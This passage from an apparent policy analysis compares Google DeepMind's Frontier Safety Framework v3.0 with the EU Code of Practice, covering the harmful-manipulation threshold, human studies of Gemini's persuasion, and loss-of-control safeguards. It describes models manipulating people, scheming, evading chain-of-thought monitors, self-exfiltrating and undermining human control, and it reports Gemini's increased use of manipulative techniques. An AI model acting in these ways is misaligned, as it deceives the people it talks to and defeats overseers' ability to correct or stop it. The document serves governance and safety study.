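METR's template is the most plausible alternative source of the shared wording. METR published the August edition less than six weeks before version 3.0, wrote it in the voice of a developer ("we will update this framework") and released it into the public domain, so any company could copy from it. Google DeepMind links to METR's material in a footnote. The template also contains several of the phrases in the table, including "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", "materially undermined", "post-market monitoring" and "model-independent information". It is impossible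 to tell from any one of these phrases alone whether Google DeepMind used the Code or the template.

Other phrases are in the Code and version 3.0 but not in the template. METR rewrote the passage about the undermined justification so that a developer updates its report after "a material change in the systemic risk landscape". The template lists a "justification for why the systemic risks posed by the model are acceptable" among the contents of a report, but the other two documents say "stemming from" instead of "posed by", and the template doesn't mention the justification being undermined there. It also omits the rule that developers needn't repeat assessments that are "still appropriate". It replaces the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" with "advanced capabilities", while Google DeepMind uses the Act's term twice, once in the opening sentence of version 3.0.

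The phrase about interfaces is the hardest to explain without the final Code. In section 2.1.1, Google DeepMind gives "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" as an example of a security mitigation. A heading in the Code's fourth appendix has exactly the same words, including the unusual hyphen. Elsewhere in version 3.0 the company uses "model weights", as the drafters did in the third draft's commitments and METR did in both editions of its template. METR's April 2025 edition, based on the third draft, has a passage on measures to "harden interfaces and restrict access to unreleased model weights". Google DeepMind uses "parameters", the final Code's word, in this sense only where it repeats the Code's heading.

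Even the phrase about failing mitigations points slightly towards the Code. In section 2.1.2, Google DeepMind lists capability improvements after the assessment and then mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" as parts of a single factor. Both appear in the same order in the Code's description of the safety margin in Measure 4.1. In the August template, the safety margin passage has only "probability of their circumvention", and the three verbs appear later, in a part about testing mitigations. Someone working only from the template would have had to combine the two passages and arrive at the Code's wording by chance.

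Google DeepMind's staff may have used both the Code and METR's template. Which one they borrowed from matters less because METR states at the top of the template that it draws primarily on the Code. Anyone who borrowed from the template would have known they were using language written for European regulators.

### Standard language, and borrowing in the other direction

Much of version 3.0 uses the ordinary language of risk management. "Acceptable level", "proportionate" and "threat modelling" are common terms, as is "residual risk", which Google DeepMind uses and the Code's glossary doesn't define. Identification and analysis are natural names for the first two steps of any risk assessment. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a stock legal phrase, and both documents had lawyers among their likely readers. If the two texts shared only these expressions, that would be weak evidence of copying.

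But a common professional vocabulary produces matches of two or three words. It doesn't explain why two organisations would independently write the same sentence about an undermined justification, or describe a security measure in the same six words when one of them normally uses a different noun.

The Code's drafters may instead have taken some of these phrases from Google, which commented on the drafts and has not said which passages it asked them to change. This seems less likely for the longer matches. The Code repeatedly uses "materially undermined", applying it to frameworks, justifications and the validity of evaluations. Version 3.0 uses the phrase twice, each time in a passage that corresponds to one of the Code's measures. If Google did suggest the wording during the drafting, it suggested it for the Code, so its appearance in version 3.0 would still link the two documents.

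The matching phrases are better evidence than the footnotes of which documents Google DeepMind's staff worked from. The footnotes cite METR, rival companies, an industry association, the UK government's guidance and, on security levels, RAND, but not the Code. On their own, they would suggest that Google DeepMind had been reading other developers' policies. But a company chooses which sources to name, and Google DeepMind may have had reasons not to name the Code. Citing it could, for instance, have encouraged readers to treat the public document as a formal statement of compliance.

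The five matching phrases aren't independent evidence, because a person with the Code open to copy one phrase could easily copy four more. If each match were five times as likely when Google DeepMind worked directly from the Code as otherwise, treating all five as independent would overstate the evidence, favouring direct use by 3,125 to one. Together, the matches still make it very likely that someone who worked on version 3.0 used the final Code or a late draft of it. They are much weaker evidence that Google DeepMind made its changes to comply, since a company might also use the Code's language to describe rules it had adopted for other reasons.

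Nearly all the matches are in passages on procedure, which cover how the company assesses a model, when it reassesses it, what it considers in a safety case and how it reviews the Framework. The definitions of the CCLs for CBRN, cyber attacks and machine learning R&D contain no comparable borrowing from the Code. Neither does the reasoning about marginal risk in section 1.6, where Google DeepMind decides how much risk it will accept.

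## Why harmful manipulation was added

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the Code's four specified systemic risks that version 2.0 of the Framework left out completely. Google DeepMind added it about ten weeks after the final Code was published, which suggests that the Code prompted the change. But researchers at the company had been working on persuasive AI since at least 2023, and their work might have led to the same threshold without European law.

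### What the threshold covers

Under version 3.0, a model reaches the manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, as it does for its other misuse CCLs.

These conditions exclude a model that persuades people only occasionally, and one that changes what people think but not what they do. The change must also happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so the victim has to be talking to it. The CCL therefore doesn't seem to cover a propagandist who has a model write thousands of fake posts and then publishes them himself, however many people read them.

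Google DeepMind treats manipulation only as misuse, in which threat actors use a model's capabilities to cause harm. A model that manipulated people in pursuit of its own goals would not count. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) covers that case. The experts surveyed for it ranked its scenarios differently because they disagreed about how well persuasion works in different contexts. Its proposed tests were still at an early stage and had been tried on language models but not on people.

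Google DeepMind calls the CCL "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The label makes little practical difference, because a model that reached the CCL would need a safety case and would face the same acceptance tests as a model that could help someone build a chemical weapon. The company was much more tentative about misalignment. It set no acceptance criteria for misalignment and, in a footnote, left it off the list of identified risk domains "because of its exploratory nature". Manipulation is on that list, although its only CCL is also called exploratory.

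Google DeepMind recommends security level 2 for harmful manipulation. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so it believes stricter security would hold back innovation too much. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommendation to a new level, 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outside groups other than states. It did the same for CBRN and cyber attacks, so it had not necessarily changed its view of manipulation.

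### The Code's definition

The table compares the CCL with the definition in Appendix 1.4 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues.

| Element | Manipulation CCL, version 3.0 | The Code, Appendix 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Beliefs and behaviour | Behaviour or beliefs |
| Kind of change | Systematic and substantial | Strategic distortion |
| Who is affected | People who interact with the model in high-stakes contexts | Large populations, or decision-makers with high stakes in their hands |
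| Source of the risk | Threat actors who misuse the model | A model that enables the distortion |
| Harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Large-scale harm, including to democratic processes |

The CCL is narrower in most respects, and Google DeepMind seems to have written it with measurement in mind. "Strategic" implies a purpose, whereas "systematically and substantially" describes how reliable and how large an effect is, which testers can try to measure.

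Both texts refer to high stakes, but the Code applies the phrase to people and Google DeepMind applies it to situations. The Code's definition would clearly cover a model that could talk a few central bankers into disastrous decisions. The CCL would cover that model only if a few successes count as systematic and Google DeepMind has identified central banking as a high-stakes context. The Framework doesn't list these contexts.

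The Code isn't very precise either. European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of pro-democracy organisations, welcomed the Code's mention of democratic processes but found the language abstract and wanted a list of concrete threats to elections, such as AI-generated messages that discourage people from voting. A signatory has to work out for itself what to test, and can use its own research to do so.

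California's SB 53 has no equivalent. It doesn't list manipulation among its kinds of incident, and harm that builds up over many separate conversations would rarely count as the single incident the law requires. If a law prompted Google DeepMind to add this CCL, it was the European one.

### Two years of research without a threshold

Google DeepMind's interest in manipulation predates the Framework. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which appeared a year before version 1.0, gives "strong manipulation skills" as an example of a capability that could pose extreme risks, alongside offensive cyber capabilities. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI and other organisations, and included Yoshua Bengio of Mila in Quebec, who later helped to lead the drafting of the Code.

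The company soon tested whether its first Gemini models could persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one dialogue. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on those models, lists this work among the company's tests for "dangerous capabilities", together with tests on cyber attacks, situational awareness and CBRN.

The research that Google DeepMind credits for the CCL is more recent. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, April 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may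 cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body.

They gave three reasons why generative AI makes manipulation more worrying. A chatbot can adjust its strategy to each reply, it can shift someone's views over a long conversation in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what chatbots write. The first two reasons are about conversation, so the CCL's clause about interactions could have come from the company's own research, which predates the first draft of the Code.

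El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguished the harm done by the process of manipulation, which undermines a person's autonomy even if it fails, from the harm that results when it succeeds. They thought existing safeguards focused too much on results. Their scope was wider than the CCL's, since it included text that one person has a model write and then sends to someone else. A footnote in their paper quotes the ban on manipulative AI then proposed for the EU AI Act, so regulation plays some part even in the explanation that the CCL came from research.

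Version 1.0 of the Framework came out a month later without a CCL for manipulation. As late as July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report on the company's next generation of models, described Framework tests only for CBRN, cyber attacks, machine learning R&D and deceptive alignment.

Google DeepMind may have had good reasons to wait, since it derives each CCL from a specific path to severe harm. El-Sayed and colleagues described the kinds of harm and the psychological mechanisms behind them, but not how persuasive a model would have to be to harm a whole society. The tests on the first Gemini models didn't show this either, because they involved persuading one person in a dialogue, which falls far short of severe harm.

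### Testing Gemini against the new threshold

The first results came two months after version 3.0, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company ran a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a Gemini chatbot that was told to win them over to a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and afterwards, and the researchers checked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

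The researchers compared the groups by odds ratio. Suppose 30 in 100 people change their minds after reading flashcards and 45 in 100 do so after talking to the chatbot. The odds are 30 to 70 in the first group and 45 to 55 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot made no difference. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL or even come near the alert threshold. It didn't publish the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model was.

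An automated test found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when asked only to help a user decide. The company saw no evidence that this made the model more effective. It based its verdict mainly on the human study, because the CCL is about what someone could achieve by misusing the model.

Outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. But FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests whether models will try to persuade people on such topics, found in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, like several rivals, almost always tried on controversial and conspiratorial subjects. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reported that GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini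 had got worse. These results don't contradict the company's verdict on the CCL, since a model may be willing to manipulate people without being good at it. They are relevant to how well the company's safeguards would work if a later model were good at it.

### A study of 10,000 people

In March 2026 the company published a much larger investigation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It comprised nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Some participants considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, and some chose between two fictitious food supplements.

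Within each subject, about a third of the participants read flashcards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The remaining third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The researchers then recorded whether participants became more convinced of a view they already held, whether they switched sides, and whether they would commit to some action or put up part of their bonus payment.

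| Subject | Measures on which the AI beat the flashcards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Three of four | More people became firmer in their view; no other significant difference |
| Public policy | Three of four | No significant difference |
| Health | One of four, and only with instructions to manipulate | More people switched sides |

In the health study, people who talked to the model without such instructions were less likely to become firmer in their view than people who read the flashcards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it repetitive, and that participants may have found the flashcards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, unusually convincing.

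In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was not. But participants' final views on policy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and creating doubt about a person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

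In the company's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) illustrates the danger with a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad health decision. In the study, the model had the least success with health, and fear was one of the techniques associated with failure. King also describes the method as a validated way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but notes that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

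The study makes the November verdict on Gemini 3 Pro look less secure. A threshold that covers several high-stakes contexts needs evidence from each, but the published figures behind the verdict came only from people in the UK and measured only petitions and donations, the actions used in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues found that results on one topic did not reliably predict results on the others, with the strongest effects in finance. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

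Even the larger study is some way from measuring what the CCL describes. The researchers counted any change of mind as a success for the model, whether it came from manipulation or from a good argument. They asked participants to risk only a few pounds or dollars, since causing real harm would be unethical. They also note that they tested one-to-one conversations, which only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies, and did not test the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. Getting from these results to the CCL's "severe scale", or to the Code's large populations, still requires a lot of expert judgement.

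### Why September 2025?

The obstacles that could explain why Google DeepMind left manipulation out of versions 1.0 and 2.0 remained when it published version 3.0. The company called the research nascent, and six months later its researchers still couldn't connect people changing their minds in a chat to harm across a society. The published results also don't contain an alarming discovery that might have forced the company to add manipulation, since Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective at manipulation than the model before it.

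This isn't decisive, because the Framework is supposed to set thresholds before models reach them. A study with 610 participants also takes time to prepare, so the one reported in November was probably under way by September. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the new CCL "operationalizes" the company's research, which the tests support, since the eight techniques that Akbulut and colleagues counted come from the 2024 paper. The research account explains well how Google DeepMind planned to measure manipulation, but is weaker on why the subject needed a formal threshold that autumn and not in February.

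In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google DeepMind's document. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, OpenAI decided to stop checking before release whether its models might persuade or manipulate people, and to monitor for manipulation after release instead. OpenAI staff had helped write the 2023 paper on extreme risks and could read everything Google DeepMind had published since, but they were still free to conclude that manipulation didn't belong among the risks to test for before release.

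So a developer didn't have to set a threshold because of the published research. Google DeepMind may have read the same evidence differently, or had unpublished results that OpenAI lacked. It clearly wasn't following an industry trend, since OpenAI, a leading rival, had just done the opposite. OpenAI also signed the Code, but it covers its European duties in a separate document, so a new duty to assess manipulation was more likely to appear in Google DeepMind's Framework than in OpenAI's.

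The new domain's name also suggests the Code's influence. Google DeepMind put its first Gemini tests under "persuasion and deception", and El-Sayed and colleagues wrote of "harmful persuasion". Version 3.0 calls the domain "harmful manipulation", the same term as in the Code. By 2026 Akbulut and colleagues were describing the 2024 paper as a taxonomy of "harmful manipulation" too. The words are too ordinary to prove much, but the change is what one would expect if Google DeepMind had put existing research under a heading taken from the Code.

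Akbulut and colleagues observe that the AI Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful results, whereas they and El-Sayed's team also care about the process. The CCL covers only results, but this resemblance to European law is weaker evidence that the law influenced it. Google DeepMind explains that the Framework is about capabilities, and its CCLs for CBRN and cyber attacks also depend on the harm that follows.

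The most likely explanation is that the Code determined when Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold, and the company's research determined most of its content. Version 3.1 adds a little support for this. It came out in April 2026, three weeks after the 10,000-person study, yet the manipulation CCL has the same wording and is still exploratory. Google DeepMind also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for CBRN and for machine learning R&D and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

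## Loss of control and safety cases

Google DeepMind had written about loss of control well before Google signed the Code. Version 2.0 of the Framework, published five months before the Code's final text, had a section on models that might undermine human control. In version 3.0, the company kept that section's thresholds and made its main changes to the rules for models that can do AI research.

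### The instrumental reasoning levels

Version 1.0 mostly left misalignment to other teams. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced it, the company described the Framework as a complement to its research on training models to act in accordance with human values. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy domain and moved most of that risk into a section on "deceptive alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It did not say how likely it thought this was.

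The section has two CCLs for instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model at level 1 can use details of its own deployment (situational awareness) and get round basic oversight (stealth) well enough to be a possible threat to human control. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. At level 2, the company couldn't rule out the danger even with a monitor, and it had no remedy but said it was researching one.

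Version 2.0 tied these levels to two arguments that a developer could make. For a model below level 1, the developer would argue that the model could not substantially undermine control. For a model at level 1, the developer would argue that the monitor would catch any attempt, and would check this with a "control evaluation", in which testers have the model try to cause harm despite the safeguards. If neither argument held, the model had reached level 2, so that level had a rough test.

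Google DeepMind removed this passage from version 3.0. It kept the definitions of both levels almost word for word but hedged the text around them. In February the company believed that monitoring "is an effective mitigation" at level 1. In September it called monitoring "one possible mitigation", which "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments, and described the whole section as "illustrative only". The Code had become final between the two versions, so the compliance account predicts the opposite change.

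The company did expand the Framework in September, in the section on machine learning R&D, but press coverage gave a different impression. iTnews reported that the company had expanded its approach to misalignment "beyond exploratory measures", although the section's heading in version 3.0 still reads "Exploratory Approach". SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) said that safety reviews would now cover models that may resist shutdown or human control. But the Framework had addressed a similar risk since February, when Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described how it dealt with deceptive models that might trick people into giving up control.

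### Why AI research became a control problem

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind treated machine learning R&D as a misuse risk because someone might use a model to build other powerful models unsafely, or to spread them. Version 3.0 keeps this concern and adds two more. A model that can speed up AI research may also be better able to undermine human control, and its usefulness may tempt developers to deploy it more widely and at higher risk. Flynn and colleagues point to such a model's potential for "undirected action" and to the likelihood that companies will build it into their own development work.

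A model in that position could do harm that a customer's chatbot could not. If it writes much of the code for training and testing its successor, a flaw in its goals could affect the next model, the tests meant to reveal the flaw, and the software that monitors both models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control inside a company as the point when staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to internal code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

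Google DeepMind also reworded both research CCLs. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower one if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. Version 3.0 kept only "has been used." Read literally, a model now reaches this level only after AI progress has sped up, which is late for a safety case that should come before large internal deployments. The company can avoid the problem by forecasting, since its risk assessment also covers whether a model "will meet" a CCL. That forecast would rest partly on signs that the company's own research was accelerating, so it might give little warning.

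The higher CCL used to require a model that could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a competitive cost. It now requires one that can automate "the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI capabilities. If "any team" means every such team, little has changed, but if automating one team is enough, a model would reach the CCL much sooner.

### How a safety case works

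Suppose Google DeepMind wants to give thousands of its engineers a coding agent that has reached the lower research CCL. Staff first build safeguards, such as limiting what the agent can access and logging what it does. They then test whether the agent, or someone misusing it, could get past those safeguards, and use the results to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must find the argument adequate before the engineers get the agent. If later monitoring shows that the argument no longer holds, staff may revise it, and any material revision goes back to the governance body.

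The table compares this process with the one in version 2.0.

| Step | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0, for machine learning R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards | Safety fine-tuning, detection of misuse, response protocols | Limits on the model's access and powers, monitoring, audits, alignment training, and measures against misuse |
| Argue and test | Safety case covering factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse | Safety case covering misuse and misalignment, in internal and external use |
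| Governance review | Before general availability | Before any external deployment and before large internal ones |
| After release | The company "will" update the safety case | The company "may" update it if monitoring shows the need |

All four steps are older than the final Code. Google DeepMind says in a footnote to version 2.0 that it derived the process from one of the deployment levels in version 1.0, which predates every draft of the Code. In another footnote, it cites a safety case template from the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind therefore didn't need the Code to come up with the idea of writing safety cases or having them reviewed.

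The wider review affects customers as well as staff. "General availability" had meant public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a limited preview for selected customers needed no review. Under version 3.0, such a preview needs a review if the model has reached a misuse or research CCL.

Internal review still has gaps. The company doesn't define "large scale", and it exempts further development, so a small team could use a model that had passed a research CCL to build its successor before anyone had approved a safety case. No outsider has to review the safety case either. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve response plans, but version 3.0 mentions only "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI researcher who reviewed version 3.1 found that the Framework "still relies on internal judgment", with limited external accountability, which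 was equally true of version 3.0.

### Does the Code require safety cases?

The Code's ten commitments and glossary do not use the term "safety case". The closest equivalent is the justification a signatory gives the AI Office in its Model Report under Measure 7.2. Samwald and colleagues also want the report to describe the safety margins and how the company decided to go ahead.

Every model with systemic risk needs a justification that covers all of its systemic risks. A good safety case could supply much of this justification, but Google DeepMind writes safety cases only for models that have reached a CCL, and each one covers only the CCLs that the model has reached.

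The gap is smaller in practice than it looks, because the Code leaves the form of the argument open. Researchers treat a finding that a model lacks dangerous capabilities as the simplest kind of safety case, called an inability argument. Google could justify a model below every CCL by sending the AI Office its test results and explaining why they rule out severe harm.

Google DeepMind's framework is stricter than the Code on timing, because its rule on large internal deployments applies even to a model that the company never plans to sell. The Code also covers internal use, since its glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, and a signatory may proceed with it only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code requires the full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market, and again when something undermines the justification. Until then, a signatory may run lighter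 tests at points it chooses.

The Code is therefore a poor explanation for this change, even if Papadatos is wrong that the AI Act excludes models used only for a company's own research. It may still have drawn Google's attention to internal use, because a signatory must tell the AI Office how it uses a model "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and someone at Google would have had to prepare that information. California's SB 53 also deals with internal use, so it might have had an effect too.

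### Two research papers

Version 3.0 cites two papers that Google DeepMind published between the third draft of the Code and the final text. These papers are the best evidence that the change came from the company's own research.

The first is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long research agenda by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) about severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and that automated research will produce better AI systems, which then speed up research further. That would leave very little time to notice problems and react, which is a reason to set a threshold for research ability even if nobody misuses the model.

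They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. In the first, developers train the model to pursue the intended goals, using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second assumes that this has failed, so developers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Such an employee is a danger to the company itself, so the approach extends to internal deployments.

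Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for misalignment:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- **Supervision:** the developer would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time.
- **Incentives:** the training process gave the model the intended goals.
- **Understanding:** the developer knows the model's inner workings well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

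They thought inability arguments suited the models of early 2025 but might soon stop working. The other three arguments had problems too. An argument from supervision fails if the AI systems doing the monitoring are also misaligned. An argument from training has to cover situations that were absent from training. Researchers were "currently far from" any argument based on understanding.

In the second paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) examined whether a developer could rule out harm from scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, the two abilities in the instrumental reasoning CCLs. They argued that a model failing these tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of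 the frontier models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability. Version 3.0 cites their paper in its definition of a safety case, where version 2.0 had cited the British template.

Some of the same people also worked on both the Framework and this research. Rohin Shah and Lewis Ho, two of the five people who developed version 2.0, were core contributors to the research agenda. Four Flynn and Anca Dragan helped write the agenda and later signed the announcement of version 3.0. Apollo and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, advised on the misalignment section of version 2.0, according to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

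One footnote links the agenda directly to the September changes. In it, Google DeepMind refers readers to section 6 of the agenda, on misalignment, for examples of safeguards on models that reach a research CCL. For misuse, it refers them to section 5, which covers that subject. In version 2.0, the company had said it was working on a "broader approach" to machine learning R&D and expected its approach to deceptive alignment to come to resemble its safety case process. Version 3.0 partly carried out this plan by making misalignment a subject of safety cases for the research CCLs.

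But the company wasn't working in isolation from the Code. The Code's drafters had placed automated AI research under "loss of human oversight" in December 2024, nine months before Google DeepMind added misalignment to its own rules on such research. Version 3.0 is also the first to mention that security measures protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", or copying its own weights out of the company. The Code lists the same danger among insider threats, and Shah and colleagues mention it too, so Google DeepMind could have taken the idea from either.

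### The Code's definition of loss of control

Flynn and colleagues refer to operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" a model, using the same three verbs in the same order as the Code's Appendix 1.4. The three verbs don't appear together in version 3.0 itself. It describes models that "can become difficult to control" or have "the potential to undermine human control", which is similar to the wording in version 2.0.

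Any one of these verbs would be natural in a discussion of misalignment, but the whole sequence probably came from the Code. If so, the Code's influence is clearer in how the company presented its revision than in the misalignment section, most of which dates from February.

The definitions differ in substance too. The Code describes an outcome and lists eight ways in which it might come about:

| Possible source of loss of control in the Code | Closest match in version 3.0 |
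|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Misalignment section; safety cases for research CCLs |
| Self-reasoning | Situational awareness, in the instrumental reasoning levels |
| Deception | Stealth, in the instrumental reasoning levels |
| Self-improvement | Research CCLs |
| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Research CCLs |
| Self-replication | Security measures against a model copying itself out |
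| Resistance to goal modification | No specific threshold |
| Power-seeking behaviour | No specific threshold |

The last two sources are tendencies, whereas CCLs measure abilities. But Google DeepMind considers a model's tendencies in safety cases for the research CCLs, and the Code doesn't require a separate threshold for every source of a risk, so the coverage is reasonably broad. The problem is that the parts of version 3.0 that deal most directly with deception and self-reasoning are the ones the company calls illustrative.

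### Can the research levels serve as tiers?

Because loss of control is a specified systemic risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for it. The instrumental reasoning levels have no acceptance criteria, so they can hardly serve as those tiers.

Google could reply that its research CCLs are the tiers for loss of control. The Code lists autonomously creating or improving AI models as a source of this risk, and version 3.0 lists undermining human control first among the dangers of these CCLs. The CCLs also have acceptance rules, recommended security levels and safety cases that cover misalignment. The Code doesn't require a tier to be called "loss of control", and tiers need only be "appropriate".

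This reply works for a model that is dangerous because it is good at AI research, but not for one that is good at deceiving its overseers and mediocre at research. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers could have enough situational awareness and stealth to reach instrumental reasoning level 1, yet be unable to replace a research team and not have accelerated AI progress. The acceptance rules in version 3.0 are unclear about such an agent. If level 1 counts as a CCL, the rule for models that have reached no CCL doesn't apply, and no other rule does either. If level 1 doesn't count because it is only illustrative, Google DeepMind may deploy the agent without a safety case.

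Such a model may be unlikely in the most extreme scenarios, because seriously undermining human control could take so much general ability that the model would be a strong researcher too. But Google defined stealth and research ability separately and tests for each on its own. A threshold for one is a poor safeguard against the other unless the two reliably rise together, and Version 3.0 offers no evidence that they do.

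It is also doubtful whether the research CCLs are measurable. The company decides what counts as "substantially" faster for the lower one, and the higher one depends on what "any team" means. The Code doesn't define "measurable", though, and lets signatories express their estimates of the risk itself in words such as "moderate", so the AI Office could accept fairly loose tiers. Apart from the Code, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also recommends that frameworks include measurable proxies for levels of risk.

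Google's best defence is that the science of loss of control wasn't ready. Even in 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* called loss of control one of the hardest risks from frontier AI to analyse concretely. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) claims to be the first to make the risk predictable. It scored 13 frontier models and found moderate risk overall, with clear differences between the models. But the researchers could check their scores only in contained simulations, because a real loss of control would be fully observable only after containment had failed.

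Measure 4.1 doesn't require a prediction, however. A tier has to describe a capability that the signatory can measure, and Google DeepMind had tests for stealth and situational awareness by May 2025. It could have made level 1 a formal tier and treated models that failed those tests as acceptable. It lacked a well-supported rule for models that passed, because the research agenda had found weaknesses in every safety argument other than inability. That explains why the criteria were missing, but it isn't an excuse under the Code, which invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

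Someone drafting the framework to meet the Code's requirements would have had good reason to keep the two arguments from version 2.0 and turn them into acceptance rules. Google DeepMind removed them, which counts against the explanation that it revised the framework to comply with the Code.

The law may nevertheless have encouraged the vaguer wording. Signatories undertake to implement their frameworks, and their regular reviews must record any failures to do so. A promise that Google DeepMind could revise freely in February 2025 might, by September, have become something for the AI Office to check. A cautious lawyer might then have preferred "may be applied" to a firm commitment, and an "illustrative" threshold to a firm one that the company wasn't sure how to handle. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would explain why the company hedged its misalignment section just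 as the rules on loss of control became binding. Google DeepMind dropped the hedging in version 3.1, which merged misalignment with machine learning R&D and gave the first stealth threshold its own acceptance rules.

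## What the Code asks for and version 3.0 leaves out

Measure 1.1 of the Code lists what a signatory's framework must contain, and Measure 1.3 covers how to keep it up to date. Google DeepMind left several of these items out of version 3.0. The omissions matter because a company writing its framework to comply would normally work through such a list.

### Ten requirements

The table compares versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the Framework with the two measures, as Samwald and colleagues wrote them. "Partial" means Google DeepMind covers the subject but omits something the Code requires. The last row comes from Measure 4.1, whose criteria signatories must describe in their frameworks.

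| Requirement | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When and why the company runs lighter evaluations (1.1) | Partial: examples only | Partial: a firmer rule, but little on why |
| Acceptance criteria for each risk (1.1) | Partial: none for misalignment | Present |
| Mitigations needed at each tier (1.1) | Partial: only illustrative for misalignment | Partial: the company may choose them once a model reaches the level |
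| Estimated dates for reaching higher tiers (1.1) | Absent | Absent |
| Whether and how outsiders influence decisions (1.1) | Partial: no process | Partial: no process |
| Who is responsible for what (1.1) | Absent | Partial: a short section without names or roles |
| How the company updates its framework (1.1) | Present | Present |
| Assessment at least every 12 months (1.3) | Present | Present |
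| Changelog saying how and why the text changed (1.3) | Absent: version numbers and dates only | Partial: how, but not why |
| Judgement of overall risk (4.1) | Absent | Absent |

Version 3.0 fully covers only two of the ten items, both in section 5.1, on updating the Framework. That section shares much of its wording with the Code but is less specific. Under the Code, each assessment should look twelve months ahead, list any failures to follow the framework and, if more failures are likely, include a plan to prevent them.

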